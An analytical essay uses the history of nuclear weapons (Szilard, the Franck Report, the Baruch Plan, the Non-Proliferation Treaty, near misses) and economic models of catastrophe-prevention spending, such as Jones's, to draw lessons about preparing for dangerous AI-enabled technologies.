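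## What does the arrival of nuclear weapons teach about preparing early?

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical test of early preparation. A physicist began to worry about them in 1933, twelve years before anyone built one, and several people predicted the arms race before it began. Their forecasts were often good but had far less effect than popular accounts suggest. Most of the people who saw the danger early had little power, and most people in power didn't try to control the bomb until it existed. By then, the United States and the Soviet Union no longer trusted each other enough to give it up.

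### Did Szilard's early start help?

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*. According to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was walking through London and had reached a set of traffic lights when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If a neutron hit an atom and made it release two neutrons, those two could hit two more atoms, which would release four. After 80 rounds of this chain reaction, more than a trillion trillion atoms would have reacted.

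Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know of any element that could sustain one. Wellerstein explains in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the patent covered what one could do if such a reaction existed. Szilard wanted to fire neutrons at one element after another, starting with iridium, which is 15 places away from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him half crank and half visionary, and thinks nobody in 1934 had a good reason to believe the plan would work.

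An early warning can speed up the development it warns about, so it may have been lucky that nobody funded Szilard's search for a nuclear chain reaction. By 1935, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of its atoms without realising it. Szilard later said he was glad not to have found the chain reaction while he was in Britain, because Germany might then have built the bomb first.

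Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report*, she found it unclear whether Szilard wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but the patent did neither.

Szilard's second effort went better. After German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, he asked other physicists not to publish anything about chain reactions. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. In 1939, Joliot-Curie's group published a paper reporting that each split uranium atom released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is nearer 2.5, which is still more than enough for a chain reaction. Grace concluded that the paper prompted several governments to start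 weapons programmes.

A single refusal was enough to end the secrecy. If ten laboratories each had a 90 per cent chance of staying silent about the same discovery, the chance that all of them would do so would be only 35 per cent. Szilard's campaign still got physicists used to having their papers checked before publication, a system the US government later took over. Grace thought his efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, although it fell far behind for other reasons.

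Szilard's most famous effort was the letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Hargittai writes that it eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein disagrees, and Grace's findings support him. Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee to pay for experiments, and by 1941 American officials had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth pursuing. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have arrived any later without the letter.

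### From a memorandum to a bomb

A more important document came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had fled the Nazis and were working at the University of Birmingham. Britain classed them as enemy aliens and kept them out of its secret radar work, which left them free to think about uranium. In March 1940, they calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of a rare form of uranium, not the tons of ordinary uranium that others had imagined. Their estimate was more than ten times too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb.

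Their memorandum also covered policy. Frisch and Peierls warned that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and that the radiation would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use the weapon. They thought the best defence against a German bomb would be the threat to reply with one, and so arrived at the central idea of nuclear deterrence five years before Hiroshima.

A British committee reported in 1941 that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. The chairman of the American committee received the report but didn't show it to his colleagues. A British visitor later came to find out what had happened to it, and persuaded several senior American scientists of its conclusion, including Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Wellerstein considers this the real turning point. Frisch and Peierls succeeded where Szilard had failed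 partly because fission was now known to be real, and partly because their argument reached someone who could fund the work.

In late 1942, Bush expected the project to cost $400 million and to start producing bombs around the beginning of 1945. It cost $2 billion, five times his estimate, and the first test took place on 16 July 1945, about six months later than he expected.

The time available to prepare therefore depends on when one starts counting. The first test came almost twelve years after Szilard's idea, six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and about two and a half years after the decision to build a bomb. Szilard had no solid evidence for his idea, so anyone who waited for evidence lost almost half of those twelve years. If events moved ten times as fast, even the full twelve years would become about 14 months.

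### How large was the jump?

*Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, measures how far the bomb departed from earlier progress. It compares explosives by the energy they release per unit of weight. This ratio rose only about threefold in the more than a thousand years between medieval gunpowder and the best chemical explosive of the early 1940s. The Nagasaki bomb then multiplied it by roughly 2,500, counting the weight of the entire bomb. That increase equals about seven more triplings, so AI Impacts estimates that the bomb represented around 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. If the earlier trend is treated as linear, the jump is still more than 3,000 years.

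People could have predicted the jump in explosive power from physics, though not by extending past trends. Scientists had known since the early 1900s that radioactive atoms held enormous amounts of energy, and H. G. Wells had put "atomic bombs" into a novel in 1914. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* attributes the jump to the gap between the energy of chemical and nuclear reactions, and identifies no obvious equivalent in AI. Even if bombs had improved steadily from the discovery of fission to the first test, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

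AI Impacts finds no such jump when it measures cost. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. Producing one more Nagasaki-type bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with a share of the whole project's cost included. By 2013, planned American warheads cost around $400 per ton. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price leaves out the bomb casing and some of the newer warheads were refurbished old ones. It suggests that explosive energy became more than 40 times cheaper after the bomb arrived, as factories grew and designs improved.

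A government that looks only for cheap weapons may overlook a dangerous weapon while its first version is still expensive. But if the first version is very expensive, other countries have a few years to prepare before everyone can afford one. Cheap AI research and automated factories would shorten that time.

### Could the first test have set fire to the air?

In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen atoms in the air fuse and release energy. If that energy made neighbouring atoms fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled to Michigan to discuss the problem with his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who checked Teller's figures, recalled in an interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that he hadn't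 believed the idea "from the first minute".

A fusion fire could spread through the atmosphere only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the losses would be greater even if nitrogen fused much more readily than anyone expected. But the surviving version of their calculation dates from 1946, a year after the test. As Wellerstein points out on his blog Restricted Data, they ended it by admitting that the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support, and that more work was highly desirable.

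In 1979, two scientists at an American weapons laboratory confirmed the conclusion by showing that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons, which is 200,000 times the full design yield of the largest bomb ever built.

The lesson for preparation depends on how confident the scientists had a right to be in July 1945. Horgan reports in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster as slightly less than one in three million. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, gives three in a million, which is about nine times as high. Bethe told Horgan that the danger never crossed his mind during the test. Both figures come from much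 later accounts, so neither is good evidence of what anyone calculated at the time.

Either figure would also leave out the chance that the calculation was wrong. Suppose that one careful physics argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and that when it does, the real chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. That alone adds a risk of one in a million, three times the risk Compton reported. These numbers are invented, but such mistakes do happen, as the hydrogen bomb test of March 1954 showed. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the scientists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

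The physicists handled the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere well in some ways. They raised it themselves, years before the test, and tried to assume the worst wherever they were unsure. But they seem to have decided on their own what risk was acceptable for everyone else. Ellsberg found no evidence that they ever told civilian leaders about it. Adolf Hitler did hear about a similar worry. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a recollection that he was not pleased that the Earth under his rule might become "a glowing star".

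In 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote a letter about a planned underwater nuclear test, complaining that even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe was hard to justify. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. General Leslie Groves, the army's head of the Manhattan Project, received a copy of the letter, but the test went ahead.

### Why did the Franck Report change so little?

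Szilard had wanted an American bomb because he feared a German one. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds as a result. By then the project was hard to stop, and the United States was still fighting Japan.

On 11 June 1945, seven scientists in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government a report on what would follow the development of the atomic bomb. They argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium could protect the American lead for more than a few years, and that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb. They recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren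 island.

Their forecast was accurate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a 1944 memorandum in which Vannevar Bush and his deputy James Conant also predicted four years. Groves and many other officials were far more complacent. Groves compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile, and thought the Soviets lacked the precision industry and high-grade uranium they needed.

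But the Franck Report came too late to influence the decision. Ten days earlier, the committee advising the president had recommended using the bomb without warning, and the first test was only five weeks away. Four leading scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered a demonstration and said they could think of none likely to end the war. Szilard then organised a petition that 70 scientists signed, but it also failed.

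A demonstration might not have prevented the arms race. Joseph Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, and seeing the bomb explode on an island would have given him much the same reason to build his own. Szilard's views were also less consistent than his later reputation suggests. In January 1944, he told Bush that the public would hardly accept strict control of uranium unless someone used powerful atomic bombs in the war.

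The scientists would have needed to start sooner, as the Danish physicist Niels Bohr did. In 1944, he urged both Winston Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. He left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt saw him mainly as a possible security risk.

### The advice not to build the hydrogen bomb

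The Soviet test in 1949 forced the United States to decide whether to build a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. In October, a committee of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer unanimously opposed a crash programme to build it. Most of its members thought the bomb could become a weapon of genocide and should never be made. Fermi and Rabi, whose warning about unlimited destructive power came from this debate, wanted the United States to first invite other countries to join it in renouncing the bomb.

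They also argued on practical grounds that restraint would carry little risk even if the Soviet Union broke such a promise. It would have to test its bomb, others would detect the test, and the United States could answer any attack with the atomic bombs it already had. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, reached much the same conclusion in the 1970s.

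President Harry Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested one comparable to the American design.

It is hard to say whether restraint would have worked. Soviet scientists had been studying the problem since at least 1948. Andrei Sakharov, who did more than anyone to design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. Szilard opposed the arms race but still wanted the United States to go ahead, because he thought the Soviet Union would. But nobody asked the Soviet Union, so the advisers' proposal was never tried. Asking would have carried little risk, particularly as neither side yet knew how to build the weapon.

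That ignorance mattered on the American side too. In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a hydrogen bomb design that would work. Oppenheimer called it "technically sweet" and dropped much of his resistance. It seems easier to keep opposing a weapon while it looks impractical, which is a reason to settle on limits before someone solves the technical problem.

### The plan to put the bomb under international control

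For a short time, the United States officially proposed to give up its nuclear weapons while it was the only country that had them. In January 1946, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-in-command, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity company. Their expert advisers, led by Oppenheimer, produced a detailed plan by March.

The advisers thought inspections alone would never be enough, so they wanted the United Nations to create an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) notes that they wanted the authority to have its own research laboratories because they thought inspectors who fell behind the science would not recognise a new threat. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no country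 could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its own territory.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal, and Baruch changed it before presenting it. On 14 June 1946, he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko responded with his own plan.

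| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and dangerous plants | The UN authority owns and runs them all | The authority runs dangerous plants, but private companies mine and refine uranium | States keep them and promise not to make bombs |
| American bombs | The United States hands them over in the last stage | The United States gives them up once controls are in place | All states destroy their bombs within three months |
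| Cheating | Other countries would notice and have plants of their own | Swift punishment, which no country could veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto remains |

Each plan asked the other side to take the first risk. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities at the start, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, compared this to a card game. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

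Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered less than he thought. If a great power seized its nuclear plants, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a UN vote could not settle that for them. In December 1946, the commission backed his plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a rejection. The commission stopped work in 1949, and the UN formally dissolved it in 1952.

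Zaidi and Dafoe argue that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had committed to building a bomb, didn't much fear an arms race and would not accept foreign inspectors. Support in Washington was also weak, because many officials expected to keep the lead for years and wanted the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army. They think the plan could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died earlier or military power had been roughly equal. But they acknowledge that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

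The deepest obstacle was that the United States and the Soviet Union needed incompatible amounts of openness. Inspections thorough enough to assure the United States that there was no secret Soviet bomb would also have revealed the location of every Soviet nuclear plant to the American air force. The Soviets had reason to worry about this, because several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The generals had no workable plan, partly because they didn't know where the targets were.

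The plan also had technical flaws that nobody knew about in 1946. It assumed that high-quality uranium was rare enough for one body to own, but by the 1950s prospectors had found it in many places. It also assumed that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which isn't possible. If governments had adopted the plan, they would have had to rebuild it within about ten years. Anyone who designs controls for a technology before it matures faces this difficulty.

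A more modest preparation succeeded. In 1947, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, pushed the government to start monitoring for foreign nuclear tests. Many policymakers were so sure of the American lead that they thought this was a waste of money. Two years later, an American aircraft over the Pacific collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb within days of the explosion. The monitoring didn't need Stalin's consent, and it was useful whether the Soviet bomb came early or late.

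### What did the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieve?

International control came back in a weaker form. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiated about disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections in return for help with nuclear power.

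In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined after the Soviet Union broke up and gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil. By this measure, the treaty looks like one of the most successful arms agreements ever made.

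The treaty deserves only part of the credit. Germany, Japan and South Korea also had American promises of protection, and many other countries had neither the money nor any reason to build a bomb. Some determined governments got round the rules. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea joined and later left, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Help with civilian nuclear power also backfired at times. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

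The treaty kept the number of possible attackers small, but it did far less about the countries that already had weapons. The world's arsenals grew by tens of thousands of warheads after 1968 before they started to shrink in the late 1980s.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The nuclear record supports this, but the partial measures took until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling eventually helped by letting each side check some of what the other was doing without sending inspectors. At ten times the speed, the arms race would have reached its 1968 level in a little over two years, and diplomats would have had only that long to agree on a treaty.

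### Uranium, software and chips

Nuclear controls work largely because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make in secret. Oppenheimer's advisers were willing to let scientific knowledge spread because nobody could build a bomb from knowledge alone. A cyberweapon, by contrast, is only information, which anyone can copy. An engineered disease is in between, because its design is information but someone still has to produce the organism.

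Advanced computer chips are the best candidate for AI's equivalent of uranium, because training and running the most capable systems takes enormous numbers of them. A few companies make these chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds all of the machines that print the most advanced ones. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are about as hard to hide as an enrichment plant.

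However, chips become less of a bottleneck every year as AI becomes more efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability has been falling tenfold a year. If that continued, a system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about ten in three years. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not fallen nearly that fast. Chips also have many harmless uses, so controls on them would cost the economy much more than controls on plutonium do.

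Controlling chips is a better way to control research than to control its results. A technology explosion would need millions of AI researchers working at once, which would take a great many chips. But once they had designed a new cyberweapon, someone might run it on an ordinary laptop. Controlling chips could delay such a weapon or limit who invents it, but could not recall it afterwards. For drones, nuclear warheads and anything else that needs factories, inspectors would still have something to inspect, as they do under older kinds of arms control.

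Zaidi and Dafoe list several other differences. Governments paid for early nuclear research and kept most of it secret, whereas companies develop most AI and sell it worldwide. An extra nuclear weapon adds little once a state has a secure second strike, but there is no obvious level of AI that a state would consider enough. Negotiators in 1946 had also seen photographs of Hiroshima. People trying to control a future weapon might have to act without such an example, and they would not have the horror of a recent world war to make radical proposals seem reasonable.

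Some of the differences help. The United States and China know much more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and their economies are much more connected. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria were also in a better position than Szilard was in 1939. They gave their warning in public, at least a decade before they expected anyone to be able to make the bacteria, and no war was pushing governments to try. But the nuclear age happened only once, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution against learning too much from how it turned out, since one large shock could have changed the outcome.

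### Eighty years of good management, or luck?

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If that is because governments managed these weapons well, perhaps they can also cope with new weapons as they appear, but it would be unwise to try the same approach again if the reason was luck.

The record itself settles less than one might expect. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would have a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without one. At 2 per cent, it would still have about a 20 per cent chance. Only annual risks above roughly 3.6 per cent would make the actual record a one-in-twenty fluke. So the absence of war is fairly good evidence against a very high risk, but it can't distinguish between a risk of one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. (Unlike a disaster that destroyed the planet, a nuclear war would probably leave people to record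 it, so the fact that we are here to ask doesn't distort the evidence much.)

Near misses give more detail, and there have been plenty:

- In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps towards exploding, and an American safety engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented it.
- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small warning charges on a Soviet submarine that was out of contact with Moscow. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
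- In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. The following June, a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings.
- In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible American missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he would use to order a launch.

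A 2014 study for Chatham House, a London think tank, counted 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone came close to using nuclear weapons. How alarming this is depends on how likely each case was to lead to war. If each had an even chance of doing so, the chance of avoiding war in all 13 would be about one in 8,000, so most of them can't have been that dangerous. If each had a one in ten chance, the chance of avoiding war would be about one in four, and if each had a one in a hundred chance, it would be nearly nine in ten.

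The individual cases suggest a mixture of good management and luck. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked other radars and satellites, found no missiles and stood down. They could do this because someone had managed the risk well and built a second system to check the first. In 1962, much depended on the temperament of one person, Vasili Arkhipov, aboard a Soviet submarine. The same was true in 1983 of Stanislav Petrov, who judged a Soviet warning to be false. A country can plan for backup radars more easily than it can plan for the right person to be on duty. Backup systems and human judgment also both need time, which faster weapons would reduce.

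Governments did improve their management of nuclear weapons, but often only after a fright. During the Cuban crisis, diplomatic messages between Moscow and Washington could take many hours to arrive. Szilard had already seen the need for something quicker. In October 1960, he spent two hours with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev (Bernstein, 1987, *Leo Szilard*), and they discussed a direct line between the two capitals. Others had proposed one too, so the idea was ready when governments wanted it. The line opened in August 1963, ten months after the crisis.

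## How much is preparation worth?

Governments usually improved their control of nuclear weapons after a fright had made the need obvious. To prepare for weapons that don't exist yet, they have to spend money while the danger is still a guess. Economists' standard method for deciding how much to spend supports tens of billions of dollars a year, provided the money reduces the danger even slightly. It gives much weaker support to the most striking figure in the debate, about 16 per cent of national income.

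### What does the money buy?

The basic rule is to keep spending until the last dollar reduces expected harm by only a dollar's worth. Expected harm is the harm a disaster would do multiplied by its probability. Suppose $10 billion cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by one in 10,000. That saves an expected 100,000 lives, at $100,000 each. If the same money cuts the chance by only one in ten million, it saves an expected 100 lives, at $100 million each.

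To compare lives with dollars, American agencies use the "value of a statistical life", estimated from what people pay to avoid small risks or the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is about the figure agencies use. By this standard, the first programme is well worth its cost and the second costs ten times too much. The spending breaks even if it cuts the risk by one in a million, but nobody can measure a change that small in the chance of something that has never happened. Whether preparation is worth the money therefore depends mostly on how well the spending works, which is usually what people know least about.

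The rule applies to each additional dollar. Suppose the first $10 billion cuts the chance by one in 10,000, and each further $10 billion cuts it by half as much as the one before. The seventh $10 billion costs $6.4 million per life saved and is worth spending, but the eighth costs $12.8 million and isn't. The average cost of all eight would be about $400,000 per life, so a government that applied the rule to the average would spend too much.

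The value of preparation also depends on whose lives a government counts. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so the first programme would cost roughly $2.4 million per American life saved, still well below the limit. A country of ten million people that paid for it alone would spend about $80 million for each of its own citizens saved, so it would do better if others paid.

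In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) notes that the United States and Europe pay for nearly all of the world's asteroid defence. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending cut the chance that an asteroid would devastate the country within ten years by roughly one in 83,000. That implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a small fraction of the official figure. Since the public mostly supports asteroid defence, she suspects that people find it hard to judge how much to spend on very unlikely disasters. Spending on AI risk would be even harder to judge, because astronomers can count asteroids and AI risk has no equivalent measure.

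### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), is the most detailed attempt to apply the rule to AI. Jones points out that at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. He also compares AI with COVID-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 per cent. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

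In his model, a typical person lives through one dangerous period, which lasts ten years in the main version. At the end of it, humanity either dies out or survives. The person chooses how much income to spend on safety in order to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here c is consumption, u(c) is the wellbeing it brings, x is spending on safety, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction at that level of spending. V is the wellbeing the person can expect from the rest of life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The model gives no weight to future generations. More safety spending means less consumption now but a better chance of enjoying V, and the best level of spending balances these two effects.

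Jones then has to assume how well the spending works. If Y is total spending, measured in years of GDP, his formula amounts to

δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^Y]

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀, which he sets at 1 per cent. Spending can remove only a share φ of that risk, and a year's GDP removes a share ξ of the removable part. He sets both shares at a half. Spending a year's GDP would then reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, and two years' GDP would reduce it to 0.625 per cent.

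With these inputs, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67 per cent. When he varied the inputs across ten million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent.

According to the paper, the best spending is zero if

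ξ × T × W < 1

where T is the length of the period in years and W is what the person would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main version W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It would fall below 1 if spending were five times less effective, or if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent.

But these results are inconsistent. If removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, nobody should pay more than that to remove part of it. Yet spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes only two-thirds of the removable risk. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but safety spending as a share of a ten-year period, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is.

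When both are measured in years, T cancels out and the left side of the condition becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so spending a year's GDP brings a benefit worth about 30% of a year's GDP. The table compares Jones's results with the same calculations in consistent units.

| Change from the main version | Jones's result, as a yearly share of GDP | In consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 per cent | 0 |
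| Initial risk of 0.5 per cent | 8.3 per cent | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2 per cent | 23.2 per cent | 0 |
| Money can remove only 20 per cent of the risk | 5.9 per cent | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20 per cent of the removable part | 7.2 per cent | 0 |
| A period of 20 years | 10.2 per cent | 0 |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5 per cent | About 5 per cent |

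These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper. According to the summary of his published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers.

His model can still support very heavy spending if the danger is greater. In consistent units, the optimal spending rises above zero once the initial risk passes about 2.4 per cent. It reaches 8.3 per cent of GDP a year at a risk of 5 per cent, and the original 15.8 per cent of GDP at a risk of 10 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, though these estimates weren't for a single decade. New weapons also account for only part of any such figure. Gilson (2026) explains that Jones has two disasters in mind, one in which someone uses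 AI to kill everyone, perhaps with an engineered virus, and another in which a superintelligent AI does it without anyone's help.

### A cheaper programme

Jones's assumption about effectiveness may be much too pessimistic for the first measures a government would pay for. He assumes that it would take all of American GDP, about $29 trillion, to remove half of the removable risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Thornley think that a programme covering nuclear war, pandemics and AI, which costs $400 billion over a decade, would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

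The world will have fewer than nine billion people over that decade, so such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. The programme would therefore save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs now and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at a steep 7 per cent a year. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points in the risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

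Shulman and Thornley support the figure of 0.1 percentage points mainly with a thought experiment. They consider a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and argue that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call that a low bar. It may well be, but in Jones's model $400 billion would cut the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth as much. This difference matters more than anything the two papers say about the value of life, and neither paper offers much evidence about which estimate is right.

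On their harshest assumptions, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or one in 1,600. A well-chosen set of measures seems able to achieve that, but a poorly chosen set could cost as much and do almost nothing.

### Why disasters can't be assessed one by one

Ian Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that when defences are expensive, a government facing several possible weapons can go wrong by assessing each defence separately and paying for every one whose benefits exceed its cost.

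In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve future consumption unless someone prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both now and later. Considered separately, each is worth preventing, because people would give up as much as 40 per cent to avoid it. But welfare is −5 if society prevents neither, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both. Preventing just one is best, though preventing both is still better than doing nothing, because paying for the first defence makes people poorer and giving up another 35 per cent then hurts more.

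The threat of a second disaster also makes the first more worth preventing. People would give up 33 per cent to avoid a disaster if it were the only one, but 40 per cent if another also threatened, because a loss hurts more when they are already likely to be poor.

Martin and Pindyck turn this into a general rule. They convert benefits and costs into changes in welfare, which they call B and K. The benefits of preventing several disasters then add up, but the costs multiply. If a society is already going to prevent disaster 1, it should prevent disaster 2 only if

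B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁

The more valuable the first defence is, the higher the ratio of B to K must be to justify the second. In the example, each disaster has a B of 0.67 and a K of 0.54, so the ratio is 1.24, below the required 1.67.

They also apply the method to seven real dangers, using numbers they describe as rough. In one version, society should prevent mega-viruses, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. If people mind large losses more, society should also prevent a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms, even though preventing either would still be worth the cost if it were the only danger.

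Paying for one programme greatly changes the case for others only when the costs are large. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about 0.14 per cent of American GDP a year, so it would hardly affect the case for anything else. A programme costing 16 per cent of GDP would need to be weighed against other claims on the money. Many small programmes can also add up to a large cost. Martin and Pindyck calculate that a society facing dozens of separate dangers should prevent only 17 of them if preventing each is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent.

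### How likely, and how soon?

Shulman and Thornley collected several estimates of the underlying risks, none of them limited to weapons that AI helps to invent.

| Event | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war (Toby Ord) | 5 per cent | 100 years |
| Thermonuclear war (the forecasting site Metaculus) | 11 per cent | Before 2070 |
| Engineered germ cuts world population by at least a tenth (Metaculus) | 7.6 per cent | By 2100 |
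| Engineered pandemic kills at least a billion (median at a 2008 conference) | 10 per cent | Before 2100 |
| AI permanently destroys humanity's potential (Ord) | 10 per cent | 100 years |

They combine Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 5 per cent for nuclear war and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics into a risk of about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. This assumes that every full-scale nuclear war would kill at least five billion people, which is near the top of the disputed range. Leaving out nuclear war would reduce the risk for the century to about 13 per cent.

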